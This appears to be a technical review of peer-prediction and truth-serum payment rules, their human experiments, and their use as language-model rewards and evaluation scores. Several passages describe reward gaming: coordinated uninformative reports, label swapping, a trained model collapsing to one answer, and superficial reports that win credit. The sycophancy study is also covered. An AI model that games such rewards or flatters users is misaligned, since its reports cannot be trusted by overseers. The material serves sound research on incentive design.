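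Honesty has only a small advantage in this case. Under the quadratic rule, with two possible signals, lying lowers the expected score by twice the square of the gap between the two forecasts. The loss is 0.128 when good and bad items are equally common and 0.029 when 90% are good. If both signals led to the same forecast, lying would not lower the expected score at all. The method therefore needs different signals to imply different beliefs about the peer, a condition that Miller and colleagues call stochastic relevance. They show that this condition fails only by coincidence.

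The organiser can cover the cost of effort by scaling up every payment by the same factor, which doesn't change which report pays best. In the equal-chance example, a participant who skips the examination and always writes "high" expects 0.479 points if the others are honest, while one who examines the item and reports honestly expects 0.537. If the examination costs $1, each point must be worth at least about $17.40 for the examination to be worthwhile. At that rate, lying lowers a participant's expected payment by about $2.20, so a bribe would have to be larger than that to buy a false report. The organiser has to judge in advance how large such outside interests might be.

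Like the two reviewers who always write "sound", participants who all write "high" regardless of their signals still earn more (0.774 each) than honest participants (0.554 or 0.516).

### Paying for surprisingly common answers

To turn reports into forecasts, the organiser of the 2005 method must know the figures in the example: the 50% of items that are good and the 0.8 and 0.3 chances of seeing "high". Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, gets the equivalent information from the participants. Each one gives an answer and then forecasts what share of participants will give each possible answer. The score is

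log(actual share giving your answer / average forecast of that share) + α × sum over answers of [actual share × log(your forecast / actual share)]

The average is a geometric mean, and α is a positive weight that the organiser chooses.

The second term, the prediction score, rewards accurate forecasts. It works like the logarithmic scoring rule and reaches its maximum of zero when a participant forecasts each answer's share exactly. The first term, the information score, rewards "surprisingly common" answers, which are more common than participants forecast on average. An answer that 30% of people give gets a positive information score if the average forecast was 20%, while a more popular answer that 70% give gets a negative score if the average forecast was 80%.

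Suppose a very large number of participants honestly report on the item from the equal-chance example, and the item is good. Then 80% answer "high" and forecast that 66.4% of participants will answer "high", while the other 20% answer "low" and forecast 41.1% for "high". The geometric mean of these forecasts across participants is 60.3%, so the information score for "high" is log(0.8/0.603), or about +0.28. "Low" gets a 20% share against a geometric mean forecast of 37.6%, so it scores about −0.63.

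Participants don't know whether the item is good, so they have to average over both possibilities:

| Answer | Score if the item is good | Score if the item is bad | Expected by someone who saw "high" | Expected by someone who saw "low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "High" | +0.28 | −0.46 | +0.08 | −0.29 |
| "Low" | −0.63 | +0.34 | −0.37 | +0.12 |

Participants do best by answering honestly, whichever signal they saw, because they expect others to underestimate how common that answer is. Someone who saw "high" expects about 66% of participants to answer "high", but expects forecasts of that share to average about 58%, because participants who saw "low" lack this evidence for "high" and will forecast a smaller share. Likewise, someone who saw "low" expects 59% of participants to answer "low" and forecasts of that share to average about 49%.

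The scheme depends on the prediction score. Suppose everyone answers "high" but forecasts that only 60% will. Each person gets an information score of log(1/0.6), about +0.51, far more than they would get by answering honestly. With α = 1, the prediction score subtracts exactly that amount because the forecast was wrong. At that weight, all participants' scores always add up to zero, so they cannot raise their combined total by coordinating.

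### What each method takes for granted

Both methods assume a common prior, meaning that before participants examine the item, they hold the same beliefs about how likely it is to be good and how signals arise. The 2005 method also requires the organiser to know this prior.

Peer prediction can fail when participants disagree with the organiser about how many items are good. For example, a participant who thinks only 20% are good, and who sees "high", expects a peer to report "high" with probability 0.50. The organiser assumes that half are good, and so treats a report of "high" as a forecast of 0.664 and a report of "low" as a forecast of 0.411. The second forecast is closer to 0.50, so the participant expects to earn 0.484 by falsely reporting "low" and 0.446 by being honest.

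Miller and colleagues suggest that organisers estimate the prior from past ratings and let participants who disagree with it state their own. Witkowski and Parkes, in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, point out that the first suggestion is circular. If people rated honestly in the past without incentives, the organiser didn't need peer prediction, and if they rated dishonestly, their ratings are a poor guide to the prior.

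Their own solution is to ask each participant to forecast a peer's signal twice, before and after examining the item. If the pessimist's forecast of "high" rose from 0.40 to 0.50, the organiser would infer that the pessimist saw "high". The organiser would infer the same about a participant with the original prior, whose forecast would rise from 0.55 to 0.664. Nobody needs to know anyone else's prior. A second version replaces the later forecast with a report of the signal, but the organiser must then know some minimum amount by which signals change people's forecasts. Both versions handle only two possible signals, and both require the organiser to collect the first forecast before the participant sees the item. A travel site could ask once at booking and again after the stay.

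Witkowski and Parkes had also dealt with the truth serum's need for a large crowd. The required size depends on the participants' prior, which the organiser doesn't know. In their Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, the organiser shifts a second participant's forecast towards the first participant's answer and scores the result against a third participant's answer. Three participants are enough, though again only for questions with two possible answers.

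| Method | Prior | Participants | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction (2005) | Shared by participants and known to the organiser | 3 or more in the original paper | A signal |
| Bayesian truth serum | Shared by participants | Many | An answer and a forecast |
| Robust Bayesian Truth Serum | Shared by participants | 3 or more | One of two answers and a forecast |
| Forecasts before and after | May differ between participants | 2 or more | A forecast before seeing the item, then a second forecast or one of two signals |

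The Peer Truth Serum is a simpler relative that needs only an answer from each participant. It pays for a match, as output agreement does, but divides the payment by how common the answer usually is. When 90% of items are good, about 75% of all reports are "high" and 25% are "low". A participant who saw "low" has a 0.34 chance of a match from reporting honestly and a 0.66 chance from lying, so the expected payments are 0.34/0.25 = 1.36 for honesty and 0.66/0.75 = 0.88 for lying. The higher payment for a rare match therefore corrects the fault in output agreement. The guarantee is weaker than those in the table because it requires participants' beliefs to be reasonably close to the published frequencies.

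Most of these methods also assume that reviewers' signals are independent once the item's quality is fixed. Two reviewers who have read the same mistaken blog post will agree more often than the calculation allows for, and can earn good scores by repeating the mistake.

### Tests with people

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports the first controlled online experiment on whether players of a peer-prediction game settle into an equilibrium. Players imagined themselves as children collecting sweets from a house of unknown type. One type gives out gummy bears 80% of the time and the other 30%, and both otherwise give out M&M's. These probabilities match the running example, with a gummy bear as "high". A clown asks each child which sweet they got and pays according to everyone's claims. The payment rules came from Jurca and Faltings, whose scheme includes the 2005 method as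 a special case.

Nearly 2,000 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, played 861 games. Those in the peer-prediction groups could not communicate but saw a summary of the others' claims after each of 20 or 30 rounds. Each worker's bonus was their average payment per round.

| Payment rule | Honest play, expected per round | All making the same claim, per round | How games ended |
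|---|---|---|---|
| 3 players, M&M's matches pay most | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | 46% all claiming M&M's, about 5% honest |
| 3 players, both matches pay the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% all claiming gummy bears, under 4% honest |
| 4 players, identical claims are not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.80 | Under 5% with three claiming one sweet and the fourth the other, none honest |
| 4 players, identical claims pay badly | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% all claiming M&M's, none honest |

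Gao and colleagues also paid a comparison group a flat $0.90 per round, whatever they claimed. Two thirds of those players were honest throughout, compared with about 15% under the first payment rule.

The first two results are unsurprising, since players found the arrangement that paid them best. The last two are more worrying. Removing the profitable ways to coordinate stopped players from coordinating but did not make them honest, even though honesty was still an equilibrium. Gao and colleagues suggest that paying people by a formula prompts them to look for a strategy when they would otherwise tell the truth.

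The experiment put peer prediction at a disadvantage in some ways. Players had nothing to examine, so honesty took no effort and the flat fee gave them no reason to be lazy. They also had many rounds to learn to coordinate, unlike people answering a one-off survey. But a policy in training gets far more rounds than these players did, so the result is a serious warning for anyone using such payments as a reward.

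The truth serum has a better record, but Lehmann argues that most of the evidence concerns the effect of telling people that they will earn the most by answering truthfully. Experimenters usually tell participants this instead of explaining the formula, an approach Lehmann calls the intimidation method. It could work just as well without a formula, and in at least one study honest participants did not earn the most.

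Truth-serum instructions can change how people answer. In an experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people donating real money gave 44% of their earnings, while people asked hypothetically said they would give 77%. With the instructions, the hypothetical figure was 47%. Barrage and Lee asked students to vote on donating to a public good. When the donation was real, 40% voted for it, compared with 81% when it was hypothetical and 66% when it was hypothetical with the instructions. The improvement appeared only among women and inexperienced participants. In a study by Baillon and colleagues, the instructions made no difference to ordinary survey answers on health and well-being, though they slightly reduced people's tendency to keep a preselected answer.

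Another experiment by Weaver and Prelec comes closer to testing the payment itself. Participants said which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones. Nobody told them that honesty would pay, but they saw their truth-serum score after each answer. They claimed to recognise fewer invented names as the survey went on, which Lehmann counts as weak evidence that the scores had an effect. But Frank and colleagues found that when people reported their own coin flips and dice rolls, showing them their scores added little to just telling them that honesty would pay. Coin flips are a poor test, though, because one person's flip gives no information about anyone else's.

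Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too thin to recommend any of these mechanisms for use in science, policy or business, and that simpler ones might be easier to test. Two trials of the Peer Truth Serum, one with students grading each other's work and one with online workers, found small but significant improvements in data quality. In both trials, researchers explained the mechanism's basic features to participants.

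### Language models as respondents

The first attempts to use the truth serum with language models borrowed the idea of surprise but paid nobody. Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, scored each candidate answer by

probability of the answer given the question / probability of the answer given only a question mark

and chose the answer with the highest ratio. Goel asks which Dutch city houses the headquarters of the government. A model may lean towards Amsterdam because Amsterdam appears so often in text of every kind. The Hague is much rarer, so its probability rises more, relative to where it started, when the model reads the question.

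Goel tried this on GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 models, mainly with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on which models tend to repeat popular misconceptions. Accuracy rose by up to 24 percentage points overall and by up to 70 points in some categories, though other categories did not improve. TruthfulQA suits a method that discounts familiar phrases, so the gains may well be smaller on other questions. As Goel acknowledges, a pretrained model does not put effort into gathering evidence or adjust its answers to earn a higher reward, so the theory of incentives does not apply directly. The ratio chooses among a model's answers but gives the model no incentive to be honest.

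A group of different models looks more like a crowd. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) combines their answers using the correlations between them. It estimates these correlations from the models' answers to many questions, without needing the correct answers or asking each model to forecast the others, as Prelec's method would. The paper also examines why traditional methods of this kind can fail when the respondents are language models that differ from one another. This method, too, combines answers without rewarding the models that gave them.

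In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used the truth serum as the training reward to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with whatever the user appears to believe. They had ChatGPT draft 1,000 true-or-false questions, each with a statement of the user's opinion, and then checked the drafts themselves. During training, the model answered each question 64 times, and each time also forecast the percentage of people who would answer "true". The researchers treated the 64 responses as a crowd, scored each one with Prelec's formula at α = 1, and trained the model with GRPO. Because each question had only two possible answers, they could calculate the reward with simple arithmetic, and no model acted as judge.

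They then asked the model 100 new questions with and without the user's opinion, and counted how often the answer changed. For SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, this flip rate fell from 23% to 4%. Its accuracy when the user stated an opinion rose from 80% to 93%.

The effect was less consistent on other models. On the same test, the flip rate rose by one to three points for Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B. It fell by nine points for Phi-3-mini, but only after the researchers used the correct answers to pick a training snapshot by hand. The automatic rule had picked one that gave the same answer with and without the user's opinion. In conversations where the user pushed back repeatedly, all five models held their positions longer on average, and the increase was significant for three of them.

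Mytsyk and colleagues also trained SmolLM3-3B on parts of the formula and on rival payment rules:

| Reward | Change in flip rate, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Full Bayesian truth serum | −19 |
| Information score alone | +24 |
| Prediction score alone | −14 |
| Correct answers, known to the trainer | −18 |
| Peer Truth Serum | −15 |
| Robust Bayesian Truth Serum | +11 |
| Robust Bayesian Truth Serum with a fixed total payment | 0 |

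The information score failed when used alone, as the theory predicts. Without a reward for accurate forecasts, an answer can seem surprisingly common just because the forecasts are bad. In this run, the model ended up giving the same answer to almost every question.

The success of the prediction score alone is harder to explain, because that score does not depend on a response's own answer. The researchers suggest that the prompt may have discouraged the model from echoing the user by telling it that it would earn a reward for answers more common than expected. They did not test this. If they are right, part of the benefit comes from the wording of the prompt rather than the reward itself, much as simply telling people that honesty is rewarded makes them more honest.

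The rival rules performed almost in reverse order of their guarantees. The Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, which in theory needs only three participants, did not help, while the Peer Truth Serum, which has the weakest guarantee of the three methods, did nearly as well as the full formula. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the extra reward for rare answers is what reduces sycophancy, but this is still a guess because the experiment had only one training run per rule and 100 test questions.

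Their proofs show that, in a large enough group, a response that echoes the user scores lower on average than an honest one, but they don't show that GRPO will therefore make the model less sycophantic. The formula also gives a group that always reports the opposite of its beliefs the same reward as an honest group, so the method relies on starting from a model that is already mostly honest.

Developers who know the correct answers can use ordinary fine-tuning instead. Fine-tuning on questions with invented user opinions cut the flip rate to 1% and used about one eightieth of the computing power that the truth serum did. The truth serum is useful when nobody has those answers, but it can only encourage a model to report what it already believes. When the user expressed no opinion, SmolLM3-3B was no more accurate after truth serum training than before.

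## Why does paying for shared information penalise distortion?

An organiser who asks a single question needs a known prior or the participants' forecasts to work out how often two participants would agree by chance. If the same participants answer many similar questions, the organiser can estimate this rate from their reports instead.

### From one question to many

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed a rule of this kind for questions with two possible answers. In its smallest version it works as follows:

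1. A participant and a peer both examine item 1. The participant also examines item 2, and the peer also examines item 3.
2. The participant earns a point if the two reports on item 1 match.
3. The participant loses a point if the report on item 2 matches the peer's report on item 3.

In the running example, where half of the items are good, two honest participants give the same answer about the same item 63% of the time. They also give the same answer about different items 50.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²), because both answers are common. The expected payment is the difference, 0.125. If both always write "high", they always match on item 1 but also always match across items 2 and 3, so they earn 0, whereas the 2005 method paid them more for this than for honesty.

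The subtraction also makes honest reporting the better choice when the answer is unpopular. When 90% of items are good, a participant who sees "low" and reports it has a 0.34 chance of matching a peer on that item and a 0.25 chance of matching a peer's report on some other item. Reporting "low" therefore adds 0.09 to the expected payment. Reporting "high" instead reduces it by 0.09, because the corresponding chances are 0.66 and 0.75.

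A participant who guesses without looking earns nothing on average. If an examination costs $1, a point worth $8 is enough to make it worthwhile, compared with about $17.40 under the 2005 method's quadratic rule. The expected payment for honest work in this example is

2 × P(good) × P(bad) × (P("high" if good) − P("high" if bad))²

so it shrinks as the items become more alike. With 90% good items it is 0.045, and a point has to be worth about $22.

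Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that working carefully and then reporting honestly is a Nash equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays any participant more. The organiser needs no prior, but the result assumes that the items look alike before anyone examines them, that participants are right at least half the time, and that they don't know who their peers are.

### Measuring what two reports share

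Kong and Schoenebeck turned the same idea into a general recipe, which is to pay each participant the mutual information between that participant's reports and a peer's. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable tells about another. To calculate it, the organiser compares how often each pair of reports occurs on the same item with how often it would occur on different items:

| Participant's report, peer's report | Same item | Different items | Ratio |
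|---|---|---|---|
| "High", "high" | 0.365 | 0.3025 | 1.21 |
| "High", "low" | 0.185 | 0.2475 | 0.75 |
| "Low", "high" | 0.185 | 0.2475 | 0.75 |
| "Low", "low" | 0.265 | 0.2025 | 1.31 |

If every ratio were 1, one report would tell nothing about the other. The f-mutual information measures how far the ratios are from that. It uses a function f that is zero at 1 and convex, which means that f of an average is never more than the average of f. The definition is

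f-mutual information = sum over pairs of [different-item frequency × f(ratio)]

Different choices of f give different measures. With f(t) = t log t, the formula becomes Shannon mutual information, the standard measure in information theory:

sum over pairs of [same-item frequency × log(ratio)]

Setting f(t) = ½|t − 1| gives total-variation information, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two frequency columns. Each of the four differences is 0.0625, so the total-variation information is 0.125. The Shannon information, using natural logarithms, is 0.032.

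The 0.125 matches the earlier figure because the expected payment under the 2013 rule equals the total-variation information when both participants are honest. Kong and Schoenebeck show this, and also that the expected payment never exceeds the total-variation information when at least one participant is not honest.

The Shannon version equals the average improvement in the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule, when someone forecasting the peer's report learns the participant's report first.

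### The data-processing inequality

Mutual information suits this purpose because of the data-processing inequality, a theorem which holds that altering a report without new information cannot raise its mutual information with another report. Write x for the participant's signal, x′ for the report that the participant makes from it, and y for the peer's report. The proof takes three steps:

1. Reports of x′ may come from several different signals. The ratio for the pair (x′, y) is therefore an average of the ratios for the pairs (x, y), weighted by the share of x′ reports that came from each signal x.
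2. Because f is convex, f of that average is at most the average of f over the original ratios.
3. Multiply both sides by the different-item frequency of (x′, y) and add up over all pairs. The left side becomes the f-mutual information between the report and y. On the right, the weights recombine into the frequencies of the original signals, which gives the f-mutual information between the signal and y. The left side is therefore no larger than the right.

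Suppose the participant flips a quarter of the reports at random. About 79% of the resulting "high" reports come from a "high" signal and 21% from a "low" one, so the ratio for "high" with the peer's "high" falls from 1.21 to 0.786 × 1.207 + 0.214 × 0.747, or 1.11. Averaging ratios above 1 with ratios below 1 brings the result closer to 1, where the information is zero. If the participant always writes "high", the average includes every signal as often as it occurs, and the ratio is exactly 1.

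The next table gives the results for four strategies when the peer is honest:

| Participant's strategy | Agreement on the same item | Agreement across items | 2013 payment | Total-variation information | Shannon information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 63% | 50.5% | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.032 |
| Flips a quarter of reports at random | 56.5% | 50.25% | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.008 |
| Always "high" | 55% | 55% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
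| Always swaps "high" and "low" | 37% | 49.5% | −0.125 | 0.125 | 0.032 |

The choice of f affects how much a distortion lowers the payment. Random flipping, for example, removes half of the total-variation information but three quarters of the Shannon information. The choice can also determine whether the payment falls at all. Suppose reviewers may answer "reject", "accept" or "strong accept", and the last two both make the same peer reports more likely. A reviewer who merges them into "accept" loses no total-variation information, because that measure adds up the differences without regard to how large each ratio is. The Shannon information does fall, unless the two answers had identical ratios.

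The proof does not require the peer to be honest, so if the organiser could pay the exact mutual information, honesty would be a dominant strategy. Kong and Schoenebeck add that when an honest participant starts to distort, the expected payments of the others cannot rise either, because mutual information is symmetric. But honesty does not always earn more than dishonesty. If every peer always writes "high", honest and dishonest participants all earn zero, and an honest one who has paid for an examination loses that money.

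### Where the theorem stops

The inequality covers any change a participant makes using only the signal and independent randomness. That includes lying some of the time, leaving out half the findings, exaggerating, and writing the same thing about every item. Xu and colleagues state it for whole texts, where it covers any rewriting done without further access to the peer's text. But the inequality applies only to the true amount of shared information. An estimate of that amount, especially one from a language model, can rise while the true amount falls.

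This argument does not cover a participant who learns something about the peer's report. In the running example, a participant who copies an honest peer's reports raises the total-variation information from 0.125 to 0.495.

Coordination can do the same without peeking. Suppose both participants agree to write "high" whenever an item's serial number is even. Their reports always match on the same item but match only half the time across items. This gives a total-variation information of 0.5, four times what honest participants earn. Subtracting agreement across items does not prevent this, because the serial number varies from item to item just as quality does.

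This does not contradict the theorem. If the signal includes everything the participant noticed about an item, it includes the serial number, so reporting the whole signal would share at least as much information as reporting the serial number alone. But the form has room for only one word, and the serial number is the more profitable entry.

### Swapped labels

The last row of the strategies table shows that consistently swapping labels earns the same payment as reporting truthfully, and this holds for any choice of f. A participant who always writes "high" for "low" and "low" for "high" only reorders the rows of the frequency table, so the mutual information stays at 0.125. It is also 0.125 if both participants swap.

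The 2013 rule penalises a participant who swaps alone, because it counts matching as a good sign. It also penalises an honest participant whose peer swaps, who earns −0.125 but could earn +0.125 by swapping too. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium under this rule but not a dominant strategy.

Zheng, Yu and Chen (2021) prove in *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* that no payment rule can fix this. Suppose there are two possible worlds that differ only in how signals are related. In the first, a participant's "high" signal usually goes with a peer's "high", and in the second it usually goes with a peer's "low". An honest participant in the second world produces the same pattern of reports as a participant who swaps labels in the first, so any payment rule pays them the same on average. Likewise, swapping labels in the second world earns the same as honesty in the first. If honesty strictly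 beats swapping in the second world, then swapping strictly beats honesty in the first. An organiser who cannot rule out either world therefore cannot make honesty strictly better in both.

The organiser needs outside knowledge about which label is which, and Dasgupta and Ghosh supply it by assuming that participants are right more often than wrong. Kong and Schoenebeck, who prove a related impossibility result, consider relabelling a minor worry because it is unnatural, risky and takes as much effort as telling the truth. That is persuasive for people marking essays, but a training algorithm doesn't avoid strategies because they are unnatural. So here, as with the truth serum, the policy has to be mostly honest at the start.

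Zheng and colleagues also find a limit on what the organiser can ask for. Suppose two participants' signals are independent once the item's quality is fixed, the organiser is unsure how those signals arise, and each answer earns its own payment. Then no payment of this type makes honesty strictly best when the organiser asks only for an average over a participant's beliefs, such as the expected quality of a paper on a five-point scale. To get that average, the organiser has to ask for enough to reconstruct the full set of probabilities.

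### How many questions are enough?

In practice the organiser has to estimate the frequencies by counting reports, which tends to overestimate the shared information, in the participants' favour. Two people who answer ten questions by tossing coins will seldom produce a table with every ratio equal to 1, so their estimated information is usually positive and they are paid for guessing. Kong and Schoenebeck avoid this problem by assuming infinitely many questions, so their guarantee is only approximate when the number is finite.

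Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, found a measure that the organiser can estimate without this bias. It needs two participants and 2C questions, where C is the number of possible answers, so four yes-or-no questions are enough. For "high" and "low", the organiser splits the four questions into two pairs and scores each pair:

- The score is 1 if the participants agree on both questions and their shared answer is "high" on one and "low" on the other.
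- The score is −1 if they disagree on both questions and each participant gives one "high" and one "low".
- The score is 0 in every other case.

The payment is the product of the two scores. Each score is the determinant of a small table of counts, and its average is proportional to the determinant of the true frequency table:

P(both "high") × P(both "low") − P("high", "low") × P("low", "high")

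This is 0.0625 in the running example. Determinants are useful here because any distortion of the reports multiplies the determinant by a fixed factor between −1 and 1. The factor is 0.5 for flipping a quarter of reports, 0 for always writing "high" and −1 for swapping labels. Multiplying the two scores squares the factor. Honest participants expect 0.0156, a participant who flips a quarter of reports expects 0.0039, and one who always writes "high" expects 0. Swapping labels still pays the same as honesty, as the impossibility results require.

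The rule works without a prior, and participants may hold different beliefs about the questions. But they must regard the questions as alike and follow the same strategy on all of them. The organiser can encourage this by shuffling the order.

The guarantee is exact, but only on average, and the payments are very noisy. With four questions, two honest participants in the running example score 1 about 4.2% of the time, −1 about 2.6% of the time, and 0 otherwise. For the average payment to cover four examinations at $1 each, a point would have to be worth $256, and honest participants would sometimes owe that amount. Kong solved an open theoretical problem, but it is unclear whether anyone would accept such a contract. More questions reduce the noise, so a practical scheme would still use many more than four.

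### When the shared information is trivial

Mutual information measures how much two reports have in common, whatever the subject. In *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) discuss Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown's objection that people often agree more closely about superficial features than about important ones. Two markers may differ over whether an essay's argument works but agree about its grammar, which takes much less effort to check. Paying them for shared information then favours checking the grammar over assessing the argument.

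Kong and Schoenebeck's own example shows how large the effect can be. Half of the essays are good, half are well written, and half are long. Quality and writing match in 80% of essays, while length has nothing to do with either. A marker judges quality correctly 70% of the time, writing 90% of the time and length always. The middle column below gives the total-variation information between two markers who both report on the same feature:

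| What both markers report | Shared information | Shared information among essays with the same writing and length |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.08 | 0.051 |
| Writing | 0.32 | 0 |
| Length | 0.50 | 0 |

Markers who look only at length earn more than six times as much as markers who judge quality, even though the length-based reports contain no information about quality.

A reviewer can add a summary of the paper's abstract to an honest assessment, and the review will then share more information with any other review that also includes one. Comparing the review with reviews of other papers removes the credit for stock phrases, which fit every paper, but not for details specific to the paper under review.

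Xu and colleagues tested something close to this. They replaced answers with "surface reports", which a model wrote from weak context such as a paper's abstract or a news story's opening paragraph. The best of their information-based scores did not fall significantly on three of seven datasets. Judges that gave verdicts did worse, because their scores could rise. On medical questions, the average verdict from Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose by 1.18 standard deviations when a surface report replaced the original answer. Information-based scores can therefore fail to penalise superficial answers enough, but in these tests they did not rise significantly for them.

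To meet this objection, the 2018 paper proposes paying only for information beyond what is already known. Conditional mutual information measures this by grouping items according to the known facts, calculating the mutual information within each group and averaging the results. The last column of the table shows the rewards when essays are compared only with others of the same length and standard of writing. Reports on those two features then earn nothing, while judgements of quality still earn 0.051.

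The truth serum already rewarded this kind of information. In the earlier example with a very large crowd, honest participants' information scores averaged about 0.10. This average equals the Shannon information between one participant's answer and the item's true quality, conditional on another participant's signal.

For essays, the organiser has to find out what a superficial reader would say. Kong and Schoenebeck assume that more expert participants know what less expert ones believe. Someone who knows that Maine is the US state closest to Africa probably also knows that most people would guess Florida. Their scheme therefore lets a marker submit a careful grade along with the grades that a quick look at the grammar or thesis statement would suggest. It pays for each level of information conditional on the levels below it, and pays more for higher levels. The organiser must either know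 the order of the levels in advance or have enough tasks to learn it from the reports.

Conditioning removes only what the organiser has measured well. Suppose the organiser in the essay example knows the writing only through a third marker, who judges it correctly 90% of the time. Among essays to which that marker gave the same grade for writing, the shared information is still 0.115 between two other markers who report on writing, but only 0.062 between two who report on quality. Reporting on writing, the easier task, therefore still pays more, so the extra weight on higher levels is essential. Conditioning also does not reduce the reward for reporting a feature that the organiser never measured, such as the serial number.

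## What changes when a language model computes the payment?

When participants can answer only "high" or "low", an organiser can fill in the frequency table by counting pairs of reports. Counting fails for written reviews because almost every review is unique, so the organiser would never see the same pair twice. A language model assigns a probability to any text, even text that nobody has written before, so the organiser can use the model's probabilities in the payment rule in place of the unknown ones. The classical guarantees then hold only to the extent that the model's probabilities resemble the real ones.

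### Predicting the other review

Lu and colleagues made this substitution in 2024, and believe they were the first to do so. Their Generative Peer Prediction Mechanism (GPPM) is the 2005 peer-prediction method with a language model standing in for the known prior:

1. Two participants review the same paper.
2. A language model receives the first review, with an instruction to act as the second reviewer.
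3. The organiser works out how probable it is that the model would now write the second participant's review, word for word.
4. The first participant earns the logarithm of that probability.

The model doesn't write anything in step 3. Language models process text in short pieces called tokens, and at each point they give a probability for every possible next token. The organiser moves through the existing review and adds up the logarithms:

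log P(y given x) = sum over the tokens of y of log P(token given x and the earlier tokens of y)

Here x is the participant's review and y is the peer's. The calculation requires access to a model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Lu and colleagues used Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta. For models that return only text, they devised a cruder version. A model splits the peer's review into separate judgements, then rates how strongly the participant's review supports or contradicts each one, from 3 to −3. The sum of the ratings replaces the change in log probability. This version ignores judgements that the peer could have made but didn't, because language models are bad at predicting what a review will leave out.

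Writing style also affects the probabilities. When two reviewers use similar vocabularies, the model predicts the words of one review well from the other, even if the reviewers disagree about the paper. Lu and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 rewrite every review in a standard format before scoring it.

Superficial content is a harder problem. A review that says only that the paper proposes a new learning algorithm makes words like "training" and "loss function" more likely in the peer's review, so it earns some credit. A variant called GSPPM (the S stands for "synopsis") also gives the model the paper's abstract and pays log P(y given x and the abstract). The abstract already makes those words likely, so a review that only restates it adds little to the payment. Kong and Schoenebeck's 2018 scheme also removed superficial information, but relied on participants to supply it.

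Lu and colleagues measure the model's error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true distribution of the peer's review and the model's forecast of it. If that error is at most ε for every review a participant might honestly write, and the peer works hard and is honest, then no lie gains more than ε points on average, so the guarantee is an approximate equilibrium. Scaling up the payment to cover the cost of effort also scales up the possible gain from lying. Suppose careful reading costs $1 more than skimming and earns an extra 0.1 points. A point must then be worth at least $10, and at that rate a lie could gain up to $10 × ε on average.

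For long texts, ε may be quite large because the errors add up over tokens. An average error of 0.01 per token comes to 3 points over a 300-token review. In the experiments, the average GPPM score fell by about that much when a GPT-4 review replaced a human one.

Those experiments used 911 reviews of 300 papers submitted to the 2020 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine learning conference, and Yelp reviews of 1,000 restaurants. On the conference papers, both mechanisms gave human reviews the highest average score, followed by reviews from GPT-4 and then GPT-3.5. But individual scores were very noisy. The human review outscored the GPT-4 review only 56% of the time under GPPM and 66% under GSPPM. When Lu and colleagues replaced a Yelp review with one of a different restaurant, the score fell in only two thirds of cases. A difference in average scores is enough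 to reward honesty over many reviews, but the rewards of someone who writes three reviews a year would depend mostly on luck.

### Scoring the gain in prediction

A long peer review is improbable whatever the participant wrote, so raw GPPM scores are hard to compare from one paper to the next. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, corrected for this in a score called GEM, the Generative Estimator for Mutual Information:

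log P(y given x) − log P(y)

Suppose the peer's review reports an error in a proof. The model might give that passage a probability of 0.001 without the participant's review, and 0.02 with a review that mentions the same error. The participant then gains log(0.02) − log(0.001), or about 3 points. The subtracted term doesn't depend on the participant's review, so the incentives are the same as under GPPM.

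With true probabilities, the average GEM score would equal the Shannon information between the two reviews. In the running example, two reports of "high" score log(0.664/0.55), or 0.19. Two reports of "low" score 0.27, and a mismatch scores −0.29. Honest participants average 0.032, the same as in the frequency table.

A variant, GEM-S, adds a synopsis to both terms, and the choice of synopsis can change which reviewers score highest. When Xu and colleagues used GEM to compare language models with human reviewers of 2023 ICLR papers, several large models scored above the human average. They still did when the synopsis was the abstract, but human reviewers scored highest when it also listed the strengths and weaknesses stated by the papers' authors. The researchers attribute this to models repeating the authors' points, which human reviewers don't bother to do.

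Removing differences in style seems to matter more than the choice of scoring model. Scores from 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models ranked the reviewing models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.93. On student reviews that an instructor had graded, GEM's rank correlation with the grades was 0.43, but it was 0.30 without the rewriting step that removes style differences. GEM-S reached 0.48, and a GPT-4o judge that rated the reviews directly reached 0.54.

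### Asking whether two reports match

Robertson and Koyejo avoid token probabilities altogether. Their score, TVD-MI, estimates total-variation information by asking a language model whether two reports describe the same item. The model answers once for the participant's report x and a peer's report y on the same item, and once for x and a report y′ on a different item. Counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, the score is

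same(x, y) − same(x, y′)

Averaged over many items, this is the share of same-item pairs that the model labels as matches minus the share of different-item pairs that it wrongly labels as matches. It has the same form as TPR − FPR in the calculation of the price of effort, but here the model classifies pairs of reports instead of right and wrong answers.

A yes-or-no answer is enough because total variation depends only on which pairs of reports are more common on the same item than on different items, meaning those with a ratio above 1. In the running example, matching pairs have ratios of 1.21 and 1.31, and mismatched pairs have 0.75. A model that answers "same" whenever two reports match does so for 63% of same-item pairs and 50.5% of different-item pairs. The difference, 0.125, equals the total-variation information. Shannon information would also require the size of each ratio, which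 a chat model is much less likely to get right.

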